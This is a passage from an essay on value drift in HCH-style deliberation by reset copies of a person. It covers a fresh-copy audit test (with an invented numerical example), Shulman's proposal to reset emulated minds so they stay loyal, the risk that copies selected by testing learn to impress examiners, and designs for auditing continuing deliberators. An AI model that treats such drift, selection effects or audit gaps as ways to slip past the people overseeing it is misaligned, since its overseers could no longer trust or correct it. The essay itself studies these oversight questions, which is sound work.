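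Some changes depend on the route but aren't mistakes. One of the five Ruths might befriend an old man at the care home and come to care deeply about him, while the other four never meet him. Nobody would tell her to give up the friendship because the others didn't form it.

### Whether contingent values need protection

Some people go further and argue that values need no protection from drift. They say that people's values come from the conditions of their lives, that different conditions would have produced different values, and that nobody has special access to moral facts that would show today's values to be the best. On this view, the wish to preserve current values is mostly attachment to the present and fear of change, and the drift that the reset is meant to prevent isn't a problem.

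Critics object that this argument from contingency applies to every value, including Newton's eventual opposition to slavery, so it can't distinguish values worth keeping from values worth losing. The claim that people shouldn't hold on to their values is also a claim about what people should do, so it needs support from some other value. Ruth can admit that a different childhood might have left her indifferent to suffering, consider herself lucky, and keep trying to prevent suffering.

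Defenders of the view can answer that they are only describing how minds adapt to their circumstances. But that description gives no reason to use or avoid a reset. Adaptation is also a poor sign of moral quality, since the nurse's contempt for demanding patients may be what gets her through an understaffed night.

I think the critics are right about this. Having a cause doesn't make a value doubtful, but some causes do give us reason to doubt it. If Ruth discovers that she would believe the opposite if she had read a different memoir, she should look at the arguments again. If they still convince her, she can keep her view.

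### Asking a fresh copy to judge the reasons

Ruth can't easily re-examine the arguments once her route has changed her. A fresh copy, who starts from the baseline and knows nothing of the route, can do it for her. Under this test, a change counts as learning if the changed person's written reasons convince a fresh copy.

At its best, the test shows whether a person's values changed because she learned something or because her life wore her down. The nurse would have to explain in writing why demanding patients deserve less care. She might have little to write beyond "you would understand if you had worked here", which probably wouldn't convince her younger self, who isn't exhausted. The man who stopped joking about people who stammer could repeat what his colleague told him, and it would probably convince a fresh copy of him as quickly as it convinced him.

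A fresh copy has the same values as the earlier self, but she is judging an argument instead of saying whether she likes its conclusion. The captain of 1753 might have hated the idea of becoming an opponent of slavery and still found Newton's pamphlet hard to answer. He might also have put it down after a page, because a strong prejudice can stop people from taking good reasons seriously. The test can also make the opposite error and accept drift as learning, since some drift comes with a persuasive case.

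HCH in effect applies this test throughout the tree. If a copy changes her mind about promises, the change can affect the output only through what she writes, and every reader is at most one lifetime from the baseline. But a reader can accept a conclusion on trust, as Eleanor did with her friend's view on eating meat, so HCH applies the test properly only if the copies ask for reasons and judge them.

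An invented example illustrates what the test might gain and lose. Suppose a continuing deliberator's values change 100 times, and 60 of the changes are sound while 40 are drift. She can put 45 of the sound changes into writing, but not the other 15.

| Kind of change | Number | Share that fresh copies accept | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, with reasons she can write down | 45 | 80% | 36 | 9 |
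| Sound, but hard to put into writing | 15 | 10% | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| Drift | 40 | 25% | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | | 47.5 | 52.5 |

Drift makes up 40 percent of all the changes but only about 21 percent of the accepted ones (10 out of 47.5). However, more than a third of the sound changes (22.5 out of 60) are rejected. Rejection is weak evidence against a change, because 43 percent of the rejected changes are sound.

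The test removes 30 cases of drift and loses 22.5 sound changes, so it is worthwhile if the average case of drift does more than three-quarters as much harm as the average sound change does good. The test also relies on fresh copies being harder to convince of drift than of sound changes. They accept 62.5 percent of the sound changes overall, and if they accepted the same share of the drift, the test would discard many changes without making the rest any more reliable.

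Repeated attempts would weaken the test badly. Suppose the deliberator may rewrite rejected cases, up to five attempts per case, and each attempt has the same chance of success as the first. Fresh copies would then accept about 51 of the sound changes and 31 of the cases of drift, so drift would make up 37 percent of what they accepted. A fresh copy wouldn't remember the earlier attempts, but the deliberator would know which arguments had nearly worked. The designers would therefore have to limit the attempts, or show each fresh copy the earlier versions and the reasons for rejecting them.

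### Minds restored to a saved state

The idea of resetting minds to stop their values from changing is older than HCH. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers software that imitates particular human brains closely enough to do the same work. The owners of such an emulation could save it when it was rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. If a task required new knowledge, they could let one copy learn it, save that copy, and make further copies from it.

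The same method could keep the copies loyal. The owners could test a saved emulation in staged situations, and its copies could agree in advance to be deleted after a limited time, before their experiences changed their values. Shulman imagines a government using billions of these copies as soldiers, officials and police, and regularly replacing old copies with fresh ones to prevent "ideological drift". Such a force could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent totalitarian state, since the resets would preserve the saved emulation's values whatever they were.

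Shulman also describes a way to improve the saved state. The owners could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, and use the best performers as the template for the next generation. This makes sense for skills that tests can measure but is much riskier for moral judgment, because copies who were good at impressing the examiners would also do well.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman, the economist Robin Hanson argues that allowing only brief copies of one central mind could greatly reduce innovation. Copies who adapt to different tasks develop different skills, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind that has them all. The copy who is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson also doubts that a large mind's values are easy to separate from the rest of it. If he is right, designers can't simply keep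 what Ruth has learned while restoring her old values, which would be the most convenient form of partial memory.

### Designs between full reset and full memory

There are still several ways to let a system remember more than HCH does. They differ in what the system can learn, what can drift, and who has to approve a change.

| Design | What it can learn | What can drift | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
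| Longer lifetimes | Skills that take weeks or months | Each copy's values during her longer life | The copy who reads her answer |
| One continuing deliberator, audited by fresh copies | Lessons from long experience that she can justify in writing | The deliberator, and her way of arguing | A fresh copy |
| Several continuing deliberators on different routes | Insights that only some routes lead to | All of them, if they face the same pressure | The deliberators by agreement, or a fresh copy |
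| Replacing the baseline with a later self | Skills and ways of seeing that resist writing | The starting point of every later copy | The previous baseline |

The simplest change is to let each copy live longer. In the earlier model, each input pushed Ruth by 0.001, and a total of 1 reversed her answer. At 20 inputs a day, her answer reverses after 50 days. A 150-hour calculus course would take her about 19 days at eight hours a day and move her by 0.38, so she could learn calculus and still give her original answer. Learning to be patient with her mother might take years, well beyond the 50 days. The designers could give long lifetimes to copies who work on technical questions and short ones to copies who judge moral arguments, but moral questions may need the longest experience.

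With an audit, a continuing deliberator can reflect for years and sometimes submit a change in her values, with her reasons, to a fresh copy. If the copy rejects the change, the designers could restore the deliberator to an earlier saved state, but she would lose everything else she had learned since. It may be better to let her continue and keep the rejected change out of the system's answers. The fresh copy should also see her notes and sources, because she might leave out inconvenient evidence without meaning to. As the deliberator learns more, a fresh copy with one day to read will find it harder to follow her. It could consult a tree of other copies, which would make HCH the auditor.

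Several deliberators can explore more than one can, and a fresh copy could judge the insights that only one of them reaches. But if they talk to one another, their agreement is weaker evidence, and watching each one for change may not be enough. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports on simulated people, played by language models, whose assigned values came from samples based on the World Values Survey. After repeated conversations, few had moved far from the values they showed in their first two. On the stricter measure, the share that drifted ranged from 1.9 percent for GPT-4o to 6.4 percent for Gemma-4-E4B. Yet the group's mix of values differed from the assigned mix, and some rare combinations became more common with every model. A simulated person who departed from the assigned values in the first conversation and did not change again would count as stable. Auditors should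 compare each deliberator with the stored baseline rather than with her own early opinions.

Replacing the baseline is the only one of these designs that passes on what Ruth can't write down. If she has become more patient with her mother, every later copy starts out more patient. But every copy also inherits any drift that came with the patience, including changes nobody noticed. Approval by the previous baseline gives some protection against a sudden change, but much less against a series of small ones.

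In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) illustrates this with Gandhi, who is offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. He would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity, so he accepts. The slightly altered Gandhi then gets the same offer. If each pill removes 1 percent of his remaining reluctance, half of it is gone after 69 pills, even though each Gandhi approved of the next. Alexander proposes committing in advance to a definite stopping point. For Ruth, this might mean storing the original baseline permanently and requiring that copy to approve every replacement.

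The same rule could have stopped Newton from turning against the slave trade. As a slave-ship captain in 1753, he might have approved of a slightly more merciful captain, who might have approved of one with doubts about the trade, and so on until one of them condemned it. If the original captain could veto every step, he might have ended the series as soon as it threatened his income. A limit on total change doesn't distinguish Gandhi's case from Newton's, because both end with values far from the original ones.

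The designers could instead keep both baselines and run a tree from each. If the original Ruth and the later Ruth agree about the care home, nobody has to decide which of them to trust. If they disagree, the copies in each tree can examine the other tree's reasons, but someone outside the trees may still have to choose. The actual Ruth is the natural person to ask, though she too will have changed since the designers saved her baseline.
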